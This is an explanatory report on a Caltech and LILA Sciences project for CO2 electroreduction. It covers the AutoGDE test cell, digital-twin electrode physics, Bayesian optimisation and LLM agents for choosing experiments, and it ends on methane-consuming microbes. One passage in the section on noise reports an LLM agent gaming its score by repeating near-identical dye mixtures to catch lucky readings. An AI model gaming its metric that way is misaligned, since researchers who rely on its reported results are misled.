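Jones and colleagues tested two nominally identical electrodes, each a porous PTFE sheet coated with about 300 nanometres of copper, in a solution of potassium bicarbonate in water. Each test held the voltage constant for ten minutes. The table shows the share of the charge that went into the main products. Figures after ± are the spread between the two electrodes, and rows without them come from one electrode. Voltages are relative to the reversible hydrogen electrode, a standard reference.

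| Voltage (V) | Current (mA/cm²) | Hydrogen | Ethylene | Alcohols | Formate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.83 | 20.7 | 47.5% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 23.5% |
| −0.93 | 27.3 ± 0.5 | 34.8 ± 8.6% | 8.1 ± 1.7% | 2.2 ± 0.5% | 19.3 ± 2.4% |
| −1.13 | 55.0 ± 2 | 13.7 ± 2.6% | 39.2 ± 0.5% | 9.1 ± 0.9% | 5.4 ± 0.4% |
| −1.23 | 73.7 ± 10 | 11.8 ± 5.9% | 49.7 ± 6.5% | 10.1 ± 0.4% | 2.6 ± 0.8% |
| −1.33 | 86.7 | 25.7% | 42.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

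Another 4% to 5% of the charge went into making methane. Between 17% and 32% is unaccounted for, and Jones and colleagues think most of it went into making carbon monoxide.

Results from the two electrodes were very close at −1.13 volts but much less so at −1.23 volts, where the best ethylene result had a spread of 6.5 percentage points. Two electrodes are too few to estimate the noise well, but an AI that compared single tests at that voltage could easily mistake random variation of a few percentage points for a better recipe.

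Jones and colleagues also compared AutoGDE with a conventional cell, using results that Agapie and Peters had published with other colleagues. At about −1.1 volts, products with two or more carbon atoms accounted for 48% of the charge in AutoGDE and 40% in the conventional cell, and hydrogen accounted for 14% and 15%, respectively. They call these results commensurate, which is fair for the totals, but the mix of products differed. Ethylene accounted for 39% of the charge in AutoGDE and 22% in the conventional cell, while alcohols accounted for 9% and 18%.

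Some alcohol may have evaporated or stayed behind in AutoGDE, and the paper reports its liquid measurements as lower limits, but that wouldn't explain the extra ethylene. The two cells also ran at different current densities, 55 and 84 mA per square centimetre. The best recipe on AutoGDE may therefore not be the best in another cell, and an AI advantage measured on this instrument would need to be checked on a larger one.

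A larger cell would also differ in its gas supply. AutoGDE's electrode has a working area of only 0.155 square centimetres, so at 55 mA per square centimetre it can turn at most about 2% of the incoming CO2 into products. The catalyst is therefore always exposed to nearly pure CO2, whereas an industrial cell would have to use up much more of its feed.

### How much time the instrument saves

Assembling a conventional cell takes 15 to 25 minutes, and AutoGDE cuts this to less than a minute. Changing and storing the liquid takes at least 10 minutes by hand and 3 minutes on AutoGDE. The chemistry takes as long as before, so the overall gain depends on the length of the test. Jones and colleagues estimate that screening could be up to four times faster with five-minute tests. With the ten-minute tests in the table, a new electrode would take about 14 minutes instead of 40, nearly three times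 faster. A second test on the same electrode would take 13 minutes instead of 20.

A single instrument running day and night for nine months could do about 28,000 tests at 14 minutes each. Even with no time lost to calibration or breakdowns, that would cover roughly one in every 360,000 of the more than 10 billion combinations the refinery team wants to explore. Faster hardware alone won't cover all of them, so the choice of experiments matters a great deal.

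More instruments would help, and they are fairly cheap, with parts costing about $21,600, not counting the equipment that analyses the products. Jones and colleagues published the drawings, software and assembly instructions for anyone to use, and Caltech had built a second copy by 2024.

Caltech has since used AutoGDE on the coated copper that the refinery will start from. In May 2026, Lai released a dataset of measurements at fixed voltages, *autoGDE chronoamperometry data on organic film-modified copper*. It accompanies a paper on CO2 reduction with simulated flue gas, the exhaust from burning fuel. Flue gas contains oxygen, which also takes up electrons at the cathode, and according to the paper's title, the coatings inhibit this unwanted reaction. The dataset is probably part of the existing data that LILA's algorithm will train on, though neither partner has listed the training data.

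### What further automation would have to change

Caltech says the project will begin by "further automating" AutoGDE but doesn't say how. The 2024 version tested electrodes but didn't make them. A person had to coat, cut, load and connect each one. Jones and colleagues thought standard laboratory robots could do all of this.

How much this matters depends on what the AI is allowed to change. Software could vary the gases, electrolytes and operating conditions without a new catalyst, but electrodes wear out. Some tests at the most negative voltages became unstable, which Jones and colleagues attribute to damage from long operation above 50 mA per square centimetre. Even if every electrode were the same, an unattended instrument would need a supply of fresh ones and a robot to swap them.

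The coatings could be easier to automate than the metal because they form from the electrolyte under a voltage, and AutoGDE already controls both. AutoGDE might be able to coat a copper electrode inside the cell and test it right afterwards. Caltech hasn't said whether it plans to do this.

A closed loop also has to wait for the slowest measurement it needs. Ethylene and hydrogen readings arrive within a minute, but researchers analysed the liquids in the vials afterwards, on separate instruments. The amounts were very small. The cell made about 18 micrograms of alcohol in the ten-minute test at −1.13 volts, assuming it was all ethanol. An AI set up to maximise ethanol can't use a test's result until a person or machine has analysed the vial.

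Until the vials are analysed, the software could estimate ethanol from ethylene. In the table's five rows, the alcohols' share is between 19% and 27% of ethylene's. But it was about 80% in the conventional cell, and the coatings are useful partly because they change such ratios. It would be better to connect the vials to an automatic analyser and let the software run other tests while it waits.

The plan to use other feedstocks adds work. The published design has gas lines for CO2 and a calibration mixture, so letting an AI mix feed gases would require more lines and flow controllers. Every new product would need its own calibration, and a substance whose fragments overlap with another's would need a different detector, as carbon monoxide already does. Corrosive gases or organic solvents might also damage parts that withstand bicarbonate.

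### What makes a model a digital twin

In the strict sense, a digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, updated with measurements from that system. A model of the copper electrode now in the cell could qualify, but a generic model of copper electrodes would not. The updated model must also predict results that nobody has measured yet.

Many people use "digital twin" more loosely. IFP, a think tank, defines them as "computer models that replicate real-world processes", and Caltech describes the ones Weber will build as computer models of the physics in the electrochemical systems. An ordinary simulation would fit either description. Caltech hasn't said how often measurements will update Weber's models, or whether each electrode will have its own.

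Suppose a researcher wants to predict how much ethylene an electrode will make at a higher pressure. An ordinary simulation solves physical equations for a typical electrode, using constants from earlier publications. A statistical fit extends the pattern in past results without using physical equations. It often works well close to the existing data, but she would have little reason to trust it at a pressure nobody has tried. A digital twin solves the physical equations using constants adjusted to recent tests of the same electrode, so its prediction should change if the electrode has recently lost some copper.

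### The equations in a cell model

The model that Weng and colleagues published is a good guide to the kind of physics a twin would need. It describes conditions along one line through the electrode, from the gas side to the electrolyte. They chose a silver catalyst because silver makes only carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which keeps the chemistry simple. The equations below use simplified notation.

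**Conservation of matter.** For each substance, the change in its flow from one depth to the next must equal what the reactions and the exchange between gas and liquid add or remove:

dN/dx = R(electrode) + R(acid–base) + R(dissolution)

N is the flow per unit of area and x is the depth. Each R is the rate at which one process adds the substance, per unit of volume, and is negative if the process removes it. The equation has no term for change over time because Weng and colleagues modeled only steady operation.

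**Gas transport.** Gas molecules diffuse from high to low concentration, and a difference in pressure also pushes the whole gas along at a speed u:

u = −(κ/μ) dp/dx

Here p is the pressure, μ is the viscosity of the gas and κ is the permeability of the porous material. Liquid in the pores slows both processes. When it fills 64% of the pore space, gas diffuses about a fifth as fast as through dry pores.

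**Ion transport.** Dissolved ions diffuse too, and the electric field also moves them:

N = −D dc/dx − (zFD/RT) c dφ/dx

The first term describes diffusion, where c is concentration. In the second term, z is the ion's charge, R the gas constant, T the temperature and φ the electric potential in the liquid. Positive and negative charges must balance everywhere in the liquid. Electrons in the solid follow Ohm's law.

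**Reaction rates.** The current from a reaction depends on how much CO2 is present and, much more strongly, on the voltage:

i = i₀ (c/c₀) exp(−αFη/RT)

The overpotential, η, is the difference between the applied voltage and the reaction's equilibrium voltage, and is negative at a cathode. The constant i₀ sets the base reaction rate, c₀ is a reference concentration, and α determines how strongly the rate depends on voltage. For carbon monoxide production on silver, α is 0.44, so another 0.1 volts makes the reaction nearly six times as fast if the CO2 supply keeps up. The increase is about fourfold for hydrogen production in alkaline conditions, where α is 0.36.

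**Acid–base balance.** Hydroxide from the cathode turns CO2 into carbonate in two steps. The first step, to bicarbonate, has this rate:

rate = k[CO₂][OH⁻] − k′[HCO₃⁻]

The square brackets stand for concentrations, and k and k′ are the rate constants of the forward and reverse reactions. With the model's value for k, half of the dissolved CO2 would disappear in about 0.03 seconds at pH 12. These reactions aren't in balance close to the catalyst, although some earlier modellers assumed they always were.

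**Dissolution.** Fresh CO2 enters the liquid film at this rate:

rate = a(D/δ)(Hp − c)

Here a is surface area per unit volume, δ is now the film's thickness, and p is the pressure of the CO2. Henry's constant, H, relates this pressure to the concentration that the liquid can hold. CO2 dissolves quickly when the film is thin and the liquid holds much less CO2 than it could.

A computer has to solve these equations together because each process affects the others. A more negative voltage speeds up the reactions, which make more hydroxide. The hydroxide removes CO2, which slows the production of carbon monoxide while hydrogen production continues. *Continuum Modeling of Porous Electrodes for Electrochemical Synthesis*, a review that Weber co-wrote, argues for such models on the grounds that the conditions inside porous electrodes are hard to measure.

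This was an ordinary simulation, not a digital twin. Weng and colleagues took their reaction constants from experiments on flat electrodes and the relation between pressure and liquid content from a fuel cell. They assumed a constant temperature and a completely dry support. Weber's later work with Ertugrul and colleagues covers copper and six products, which is much closer to what the refinery needs.

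### Comparing a model with measurements

A Canadian team compared a similar model with data from 90 electrodes that robots had made and tested, three copies each of 30 designs (Grega, Therrien and colleagues, 2025, *A physics-based data-driven model for CO2 gas diffusion electrodes to drive automated laboratories*). The designs differed in their mix of copper and silver and in their polymer layers. All the electrodes ran at 233 mA per square centimetre, and the team tried to predict what share of the charge went into making ethylene and what share into carbon monoxide.

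Published reaction constants differ by orders of magnitude between studies, and the predictions are highly sensitive to some of them. Changing α for ethylene by 1% changed ethylene's predicted share by 9.4% of its value, because α appears inside an exponential. Grega and colleagues therefore used software to infer the constants from the measurements, along with properties such as the porosity of each electrode. They then added a statistical correction for the physical model's remaining errors.

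On electrodes left out of the fitting, the combined model was off by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Two purely statistical methods were off by 4.5 and 4.8 points, and the physical model without the correction was off by 4.8. The improvement came from combining the two approaches, so the refinery team would probably benefit from using measurements to correct a physical model too.

The paper does not specify whether copies of the same electrode design were in both the fitting data and the test data. If they were, the test may have been fairly easy, because the model had already been fitted to electrodes similar to some of those it had to predict. The inferred porosities and particle sizes were plausible, but nobody had measured them. The software inferred six hidden properties per electrode from data with only two measured outputs, so other sets of values might have fitted about as well.

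AutoGDE could provide better data for this purpose because it measures more products and its reference electrode can isolate the voltage at the cathode. The Canadian laboratory could measure only the voltage across the whole cell, so the software had to try 1,000 possible cathode voltages and find the ones that matched the current.

### When the electrode floods or the copper changes shape

The last row of the AutoGDE table would be a good test for a twin. Between −1.23 and −1.33 volts, hydrogen's share rose from about 12% to 26% and ethylene's share fell. CO2 may have run short because the faster reactions made more hydroxide, as happens in the model of Grega and colleagues. The electrode may have flooded, or the copper may have changed. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the product shares alone aren't enough to tell which one was responsible.

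Flooding can greatly reduce the share of charge that goes to making carbon monoxide. *Electrowetting limits electrochemical CO2 reduction in carbon-free gas diffusion electrodes* compares a carbon-free electrode with a carbon-based one. At 100 mA per square centimetre, they performed about equally well. At 200 mA, 86% of the charge went to making carbon monoxide on the carbon-based electrode, but only 35% did on the carbon-free one. The researchers had expected 69% on the carbon-free electrode, based on how easily gas diffused through the two materials. They attribute the rest of the drop to electrolyte that the voltage had drawn into the pores. A model that assumes the support stays dry would miss this effect.

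Weng and colleagues' equations can describe some flooding because their inputs include the share of the pores filled with liquid. A twin could raise that share as the electrode got wetter, but it would also need equations for liquid in the support and a way to detect flooding. In the experiments reported in *CO2 Loss into Solution*, small amounts of electrolyte came out of the gas outlet whenever the cell had switched to making mostly hydrogen. A liquid sensor in AutoGDE's gas line might therefore be a cheap and useful addition.

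Flooding also affects some electrodes more than others. In *When Flooding Is Not Catastrophic*, Baumgartner, Koopman and colleagues (2022) tested six commercial carbon supports and found that woven ones can keep working when liquid gets in. A twin fitted to a PTFE electrode would have to be refitted from scratch for a woven one.

Changes in the copper are harder to handle. Copper atoms can dissolve during the reaction and settle elsewhere on the surface. *Cu+ transient species mediate Cu catalyst reconstruction during CO2 electroreduction* reports evidence from mass spectrometry and light absorption that fits this process. Kok, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a commonly reported reason why copper catalysts lose selectivity in *Role of the Copper Microstructure on Ethylene Stability during CO2 Electrolysis*. Different copper surfaces favour different products, so the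 reaction constants change with the surface's shape. New measurements could show that the constants had changed, but the model couldn't predict the next change because none of the equations above describes the movement of copper atoms.

The model is still a twin of a flooded or altered electrode if new data keep its predictions accurate. If nobody updates it, it simulates an electrode that no longer exists. The hardest failure to detect is an update that assumes the wrong cause. Software might fit the extra hydrogen by changing a reaction constant when the cause was flooding. The model would then match every past measurement but still lead the AI to look for a new electrolyte when the cell needed a different gas pressure. The JCAP report describes how people can similarly mistake an effect of the cell's geometry for a decaying catalyst.

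To narrow down the cause of a bad result at −1.33 volts, AutoGDE could refill the cell and repeat the test at −1.13 volts, which would take about 13 minutes. If the result matched the earlier one at −1.13 volts, a temporary shortage of CO2 would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the electrode would probably have flooded or changed, and the twin would need new values before anyone relied on its next prediction.

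## How AI would choose the refinery's experiments

The AI would use AutoGDE's measurements and the digital twins' predictions to choose which recipe to test next. LILA aims to show that an AI agent can do this better than conventional trial and error.

### Automated, closed-loop and agentic laboratories

People use "self-driving", "autonomous" and "agentic" loosely for laboratories that divide work between people and machines in different ways. In an automated laboratory, machines carry out a list of tests written by a person. In a closed loop, software picks each new test after analysing earlier results. An AI agent also does some of the reasoning behind that choice, such as setting intermediate goals, reading the literature or deciding which kind of model to fit.

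The terms overlap. The review *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) calls a closed-loop system named CAMEO an "autonomous agent", although CAMEO picks its experiments with a statistical method. It also covers newer systems in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes control code and analyses results. LLM agents increasingly serve as interfaces to a laboratory's software, documents and protocols, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

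*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports six closed-loop runs on the same robot. In each, the robot did the same work, mixing red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to try to make a mixture that absorbed light in a target pattern. A fixed optimisation program chose the mixtures in three runs. In the other three, an LLM agent looked at the results so far, wrote its own code to fit curves to them and chose the next mixture, changing its approach along the way.

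For the refinery, Caltech has announced four steps that LILA's algorithm would take:

1. Train on existing AutoGDE data about CO2 reduction.
2. Analyse new data from the instrument.
3. Decide which experiment to do next.
4. Send the instrument instructions to start that experiment.

The first step is preparation, and the other three form a closed loop. None of these steps requires an agent, since the fixed program in the dye experiment also analysed results, chose mixtures and set the robot to work. But Caltech describes the project as an "AI Scientist" with an automated laboratory, and LILA calls its software an AI agent. Neither has said what the agent would do beyond the four steps. Caltech says the last three steps will happen "eventually", so it is unclear how much of the loop the team will complete in nine months.

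### More than 10 billion combinations

Neither Caltech nor LILA explains the figure of 10 billion, but ten settings with ten possible values each would give that many combinations. At 100 tests a day, roughly what one AutoGDE could manage without a break, testing them all would take about 274,000 years. The software therefore has to rule out nearly all of them by inference, which it can do because similar recipes usually give similar results. If a cell makes almost no ethylene at 20°C or at 30°C, it probably won't make much at 25°C either.

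The total matters less than how rare the good recipes are. Suppose a fraction p of all recipes is good enough, and a researcher picks recipes at random. The chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to one half when:

n ≈ 0.69/p

This formula doesn't include the number of combinations. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to describe random search. It also found that self-driving laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many tests as the method they were compared with, usually random search. The table applies both figures at 100 tests a day.

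| How rare a good recipe is | Random tests for an even chance of finding one | Time at random | Time if six times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 7 days | about 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 1.9 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 190 years | 32 years |

With a sixfold speed-up, nine months would probably be long enough to find a one-in-100,000 recipe, but far too short for one in 10 million. Nobody knows which row is closest to the refinery's problem. The speed-up also varies from problem to problem, so the last column is only a rough guide.

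### How active learning picks a test

LILA's announcement of the refinery doesn't describe the algorithm. The standard method for this kind of search is active learning, usually in the form of Bayesian optimisation, and it works like this:

1. The laboratory runs a few starting tests, spread widely over the possible settings.
2. Software fits a model to the results. For every untested recipe, the model gives a predicted value and an uncertainty.
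3. A rule, called an acquisition function, combines the two numbers into a score.
4. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score.
5. The software adds the result to its data, refits the model and returns to step 3, until the team runs out of time or the results stop improving.

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Its uncertainty is small near recipes the laboratory has already tested and grows with distance from them.

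Suppose the goal is to put as much of the charge as possible into ethylene. The model predicts 50% for recipe A, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and 44% for recipe B, with an uncertainty of 8. A simple rule scores each recipe as:

score = prediction + k × uncertainty

With k set to 2, A scores 54 and B scores 60, so the laboratory tests B, even though B will probably turn out worse than A. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the uncertainties are standard deviations, A has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 55%, while B has about an 8% chance. B is therefore more likely to produce a large improvement, and the model will learn more from its result.

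If the test of B gives 46% and its uncertainty falls to 2, B's score drops to 50 and A is next. The result also changes the predictions for similar recipes. The weight k sets the balance between exploring unfamiliar recipes and exploiting familiar ones. In this example, before the test, any k above 1 favours B and any k below 1 favours A.

Another common rule, expected improvement, asks by how much a recipe would beat the best result so far, on average, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

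EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here μ is the prediction, σ is the uncertainty, and b is the best result so far. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. If the best result so far is 50%, A's expected improvement is 0.8 points and B's is 1.0, so B is chosen again. If the best result is 49%, A's expected improvement is 1.4 points and B's is 1.3, so A is chosen. Two reasonable rules can therefore lead to different experiments from the same predictions, and the choice of rule affects how fast a search goes.

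### Several goals at once

Selectivity, efficiency and durability often conflict, so no single recipe is likely to be best at all three. The software looks for the Pareto front, the set of recipes for which any gain on one goal requires a loss on another.

Software often scores progress by the area that the front covers, or the volume if there are three goals. For example, the two goals might be the share of charge going into ethylene and the share of its performance that a cell keeps after a stress test. Recipe P reaches 60% and 30%, and recipe Q reaches 40% and 50%. P covers a rectangle of 60 × 30 = 1,800, and Q adds another 40 × 20 = 800, for a total of 2,600. A new recipe at 50% and 45% would be best at neither goal but would add 150 to the total. One at 62% and 20% would be best for ethylene but would add only 40. A search that tries to increase the area would therefore rank the first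 new recipe higher. When predictions are uncertain, the software calculates the average gain expected from each recipe.

*A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to thin metal films that had to conduct well but form at a low temperature. Adesiji and colleagues report that, in a simulation based on the paper's data, the software covered as much area with 100 tests as 10,000 random tests did, the largest speed-up in their review.

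Durability is the hardest of LILA's goals to test because it takes so long to measure. A loop that completes 100 tests a day can't wait a month for each result, so it has to use a short stress test, and the ranking from that test may not hold later.

### What physics can add

A plain Gaussian process starts from the same guess for every recipe. A physical model can replace that guess with a prediction for each recipe, so the process only has to learn the model's errors. This is one way Weber's digital twins could help the search.

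Grega and colleagues tested the idea on their 90 electrodes. These came from AdaCarbon, a set of seven robotic modules at the University of British Columbia that make and test electrodes about three times as fast as people working by hand. The robots had already made and tested the electrodes, so the search for the best design was a simulation. It started with results for three of the 30 designs, then picked from the other 27 until it found the one that made the most ethylene. Random picking would take 13 steps on average. An ensemble of neural networks took about 6.5, a plain Gaussian process 4.5, and a Gaussian process with the physical model 4.2.

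Adding physics halved the prediction error but saved less than one test. A model only has to rank the best design first to find it, and a plain Gaussian process could already do that fairly well with 27 candidates. Grega and colleagues call the gain small and want tests in which the software can choose any value of a setting, as the refinery's software presumably would.

Physical models have helped much more in other work. Adesiji and colleagues list a study of tough mechanical structures in which a search needed a tenth as many experiments when it started from computer simulations. The refinery's digital twins could help as much if they are accurate across a wide range of recipes, but a wrong physical model would at first direct the search toward the wrong recipes.

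### LILA Sciences and its published system

LILA began in 2023 in the laboratories of Flagship Pioneering, an American company that creates and funds biotechnology firms. It had raised $550 million by October 2025, according to von Maltzahn's *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2025). That is more than 700 times the largest possible Phase I award. LILA is building what it calls AI Science Factories, laboratories meant to run the whole scientific method autonomously. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes LILA's agents as already "driving every part of the scientific method", from hypotheses to experiments and analysis.

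LILA's most detailed account of its catalyst work, *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (Jenewein, Habib Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), describes a system with a larger role for people. The paper reports a search for a material to speed up the production of oxygen from water in acid. Hydrogen electrolysers need such a catalyst at the anode and now depend on iridium or ruthenium, which are very scarce. John Gregoire, a co-author, told Latitude Media that this was "a good exemplar problem" for the company.

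Machines carried out over 90% of the laboratory work, while people moved samples between stations and started the instruments. The software made its choices in stages:

1. Several kinds of model compete in each round, and the one that best predicts results left out of its training wins. Many copies, each trained on a different sample of the data, provide the uncertainty.
2. A set of acquisition rules scores the candidates. One rule looks for gains in the Pareto front, some explore at random, and "active search" hunts for rare, high-performing materials. Another estimates how much a test would improve later choices.
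3. An LLM decides which rule to use in each round, adjusts its settings and picks from the top-ranked candidates, with a written reason. It doesn't predict how well a catalyst will perform.
4. People review the choices, particularly early on.

The system is a closed loop directed by an AI agent under human supervision. It is the best public guide to what LILA might bring to the refinery, especially because Faezeh Habib Zadeh, the company's scientist on the refinery team, is one of the paper's two lead authors. LILA hasn't said that the refinery will use the same system.

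The laboratory screened 2,942 catalysts made from 53 combinations of 26 elements, at about 240 a week. The search led to palladium oxides with small amounts of other metals. The best contained traces of indium and manganese, less than 0.1% of the metal atoms. It kept its overpotential, or extra voltage, below 0.5 volts for over 1,000 hours and lost only 4% of its palladium. Plain palladium oxide passed 0.5 volts after about 200 hours, and a version with nickel and tantalum after about 470. All three had performed similarly in the initial ten-minute test, and it took hundreds of hours of testing to show which would last.

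Jenewein and colleagues then tested how much the choice of method had mattered. They trained a model on all their data and used different methods to search it for catalysts containing palladium. The table shows how many combinations of elements had to be tried with each method to reach a 90% chance of selecting one.

| Method | Combinations needed |
|---|---|
| Active search | 10 |
| LILA's full system | 11 |
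| Bayesian optimisation with a fixed rule | 18 |
| Random search | 18 |
| LLM alone, told the results | Not reached in 50 (25% chance at best) |
| LLM alone, not told the results | Not reached in 50 (never selected palladium) |

In a second comparison, which used only measured results, LILA's system advanced the Pareto front faster than every other method. Bayesian optimisation did about as well as random search, and the LLM alone did worse.

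Jenewein and colleagues link the poor performance of Bayesian optimisation to the mixture of numbers and categories in their search. Software can easily calculate how similar two temperatures are, but comparing two metals, electrolytes or feed gases is much harder. The refinery's recipes would contain the same kind of mixture.

These results favour LILA's approach, but all the authors work for the company, and the comparisons replay data that its own system had largely chosen to collect. Comparing the methods in live experiments would be more convincing. A single fixed rule, active search, also found palladium about as fast as the full system. The benefit of the LLM layer seems to be that nobody has to know in advance which rule will work.

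### Can an LLM choose experiments by itself?

LILA's tests suggest that an LLM is a poor substitute for active learning. Jenewein and colleagues also cite a study in which LLM agents working on genetics and chemistry performed no worse when researchers replaced the true results with shuffled ones. The agents apparently relied on what they already knew and learned little from the experiments.

Qin and colleagues found the opposite. Their LLM matched the three target colours in 10, 23 and 11 tests. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 tests for the first two and failed to match the third in 48. The prompt hid that the task was about colour, so the LLM couldn't rely on knowledge of dyes. The LLM cost $20.83 for all three runs, or about 14 cents per choice. It took 19 seconds to make each choice, while the optimiser took 16, but this difference hardly mattered because each physical test took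 about four and a half minutes.

The contest was uneven because the optimiser had to start with 12 random mixtures, whereas the LLM began with an equal mix of all four liquids and then each liquid alone. The LLM matched two of the targets before the optimiser would have chosen its first non-random mixture. Each method also had only one run per target, and mixing dyes is a simple problem with three free settings.

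Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Qin and colleagues let their LLM write and run code, so it could fit a model to the data before each choice. LILA's LLM-only version chose from a list without a separate model or any calculated uncertainty. LILA also used an older LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, while Qin and colleagues used Claude Opus 5. It would make sense for the refinery team to give an LLM good statistical tools and test it against them, because its value depends heavily on how the team uses it.

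### Closed loops in related chemistry

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built CRESt, a system that combines robots, Bayesian optimisation and AI models that handle both text and images. It uses earlier literature, comments from people and its own measurements. MIT News reported in 2025 that the team explored more than 900 chemistries in 3,500 electrochemical tests. The three-month project produced an eight-element catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate. The catalyst's performance for a given cost was 9.3 times that of existing catalysts, according to a summary by JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos. CRESt also uses cameras and AI to suggest explanations when an experiment goes wrong, which would be useful on an unattended AutoGDE.

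AutoGDE could do 3,500 tests in about five weeks, so a search of that size is realistic for the refinery. But the totals don't show how much the AI contributed beyond what thousands of tests would have found without it. Jenewein and colleagues add that such systems have mainly optimised catalyst activity. LILA's goals include durability as well.

The closest match to the refinery's chemistry comes from the University of British Columbia. In *Artificial intelligence-driven optimization of closed-loop CO2 capture and conversion*, Kim, de Hepcée and colleagues (2026) captured CO2 from simulated flue gas in a liquid and converted it to carbon monoxide in an electrolyser. The "closed loop" in the title refers to the liquid, which circulates between the capture and conversion parts of the system. Researchers ran the experiments, and an algorithm selected the conditions to try.

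The two goals conflict because the liquid captures CO2 best when it is strongly alkaline, while the electrolyser works best when the liquid is less alkaline. Kim and colleagues let the algorithm vary the temperature, the current and the flow rates of the gas and the liquid. They estimate that testing just 15 values of each setting could take decades. After eight starting experiments and 21 that the algorithm chose, they captured 83% of the CO2 and used 42% of the charge to make carbon monoxide. Both figures had been 30% in the group's earlier work. The improved system ran for 80 hours without a noticeable decline.

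Twenty-nine tests are very few for such a gain, and the refinery could run that many in a day. But the gain is relative to an earlier system, not to a chemist or a random search given the same 29 tests, so it doesn't show how much the AI sped up the search. The problem was also simpler than getting a copper catalyst to favour ethylene or ethanol, because carbon monoxide was the only carbon product. Even after the improvement, the estimated cost of carbon monoxide was $0.86 per kilogram, above the market price of about $0.60.

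### Would the AI beat trial and error?

Noise could mislead the software, because a search for the highest value tends to pick recipes that scored well by chance. If the 6.5-point spread in AutoGDE's best ethylene result were the standard deviation of a single test, the best-scoring of 100 equally good recipes would appear about 16 points better than it really was. Separating two recipes that truly differed by 3 points would take about 38 tests of each.

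An agent can learn to exploit measurement noise. When the LLM in the dye experiment concluded that the remaining error was random, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from a lucky reading. In one run it used simulations to work out how best to do this. The refinery's agent would need a goal that rewards reliable performance, such as an average over several electrodes, rather than the best single measurement.

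A Gaussian process can limit the damage by treating every result as uncertain and combining evidence from similar recipes, so the team doesn't have to repeat each one 38 times. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm designed for noisy data and set it to assume an uncertainty of 15%. They needed that allowance because one of their experiments performed much worse than others under similar conditions. The team can also remake and retest the best recipes. LILA did this with its palladium catalysts, and the new films' overpotentials were within 15 millivolts of the originals. But noise still slows the search. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, it sharply increased the number of tests that the most complicated searches needed.

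A second worry is that the AI will outperform only a weak baseline. LILA hasn't defined "conventional trial-and-error experimentation". Adesiji and colleagues collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies, and the most common baseline was random search, although competent chemists don't choose experiments at random. Most of the comparisons also used old data rather than new experiments. One of these, in a paper that Gregoire and Joel Haber of the refinery team co-wrote, used measurements of 2,121 catalysts and found that software needed up to 20 times fewer tests than random search.

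The few comparisons with people are more modest but still favourable. In one, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to improve the yield of a reaction, using a large set of existing results. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser's average overtook theirs by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In another problem, with only temperature to adjust, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. Across the review, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 100 times and tended to be larger in problems with more settings, which is encouraging for the refinery.

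AutoGDE is fast enough to compare AI-guided and chemist-guided searches fairly. The advantage of active learning over random search usually peaks at 10 to 20 tests per setting, or 100 to 200 tests for a recipe with ten settings. The team could run three searches guided by the AI and three guided by experienced chemists, each with 150 tests, in only about nine days of instrument time. This would directly measure the AI advantage that DOE wants to see.

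Applying a model to new chemistry is a harder problem. Data on CO2 reduction over coated copper may not help much with nitrogen and sulfur compounds. Jenewein and colleagues warn that their model "cannot be trusted to rank compositions far from its training distribution". A good model should assign a large uncertainty to unfamiliar recipes, which would prompt the software to test some of them. But it may underestimate that uncertainty, because it has no data to show how wrong its predictions are. The reaction constants would change with a new feed, although the physical equations for the movement of gas and ions would still apply.

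LILA aims for a "generalizable blueprint" that others could apply to further reactions. The method could plausibly transfer, since active learning has worked on materials as different as solar cells, drugs and concrete, but a model trained on ethylene is much less likely to predict how a sulfur compound behaves. The team would probably have to collect new data for a new feed, but 100 to 200 tests would take only a day or two once AutoGDE could handle the chemicals and measure the products.

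## Microbes that consume methane by passing electrons

The microbes in Victoria Orphan's project take electrons from methane and turn its carbon into bicarbonate, a dissolved form of carbon dioxide. This is nearly the reverse of what the refinery would do, which is use electricity to add electrons to carbon dioxide. The microbes live in clumps of two species in oxygen-free mud. Most researchers now think that electrons pass directly from one species to the other through the material between the cells.

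### Two partners, one reaction

In Orphan's consortia, or groups of interdependent microbes, one partner is an ANME archaeon and the other is a sulfate-reducing bacterium, which uses sulfate from seawater much as animals use oxygen, as a place to put spare electrons. Some consortia have a core of archaea inside a shell of bacteria, while in others the two kinds of cell are mixed. In laboratory cultures they can grow to hundreds of micrometres across. Together, the partners carry out this reaction:

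CH₄ + SO₄²⁻ → HCO₃⁻ + HS⁻ + H₂O

Each partner does half of it:

- Archaeon: CH₄ + 3H₂O → HCO₃⁻ + 9H⁺ + 8e⁻
- Bacterium: SO₄²⁻ + 9H⁺ + 8e⁻ → HS⁻ + 4H₂O

Every methane molecule therefore supplies eight electrons, which is exactly what the bacterium needs to turn one sulfate ion into sulfide.

ANME are close relatives of the archaea that make methane, and they use the same enzymes in the opposite direction. Making methane releases energy, so reversing the process requires energy unless something keeps removing the electrons. The bacteria can remove them but can't break down methane. Neither microbe can consume methane alone, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College.

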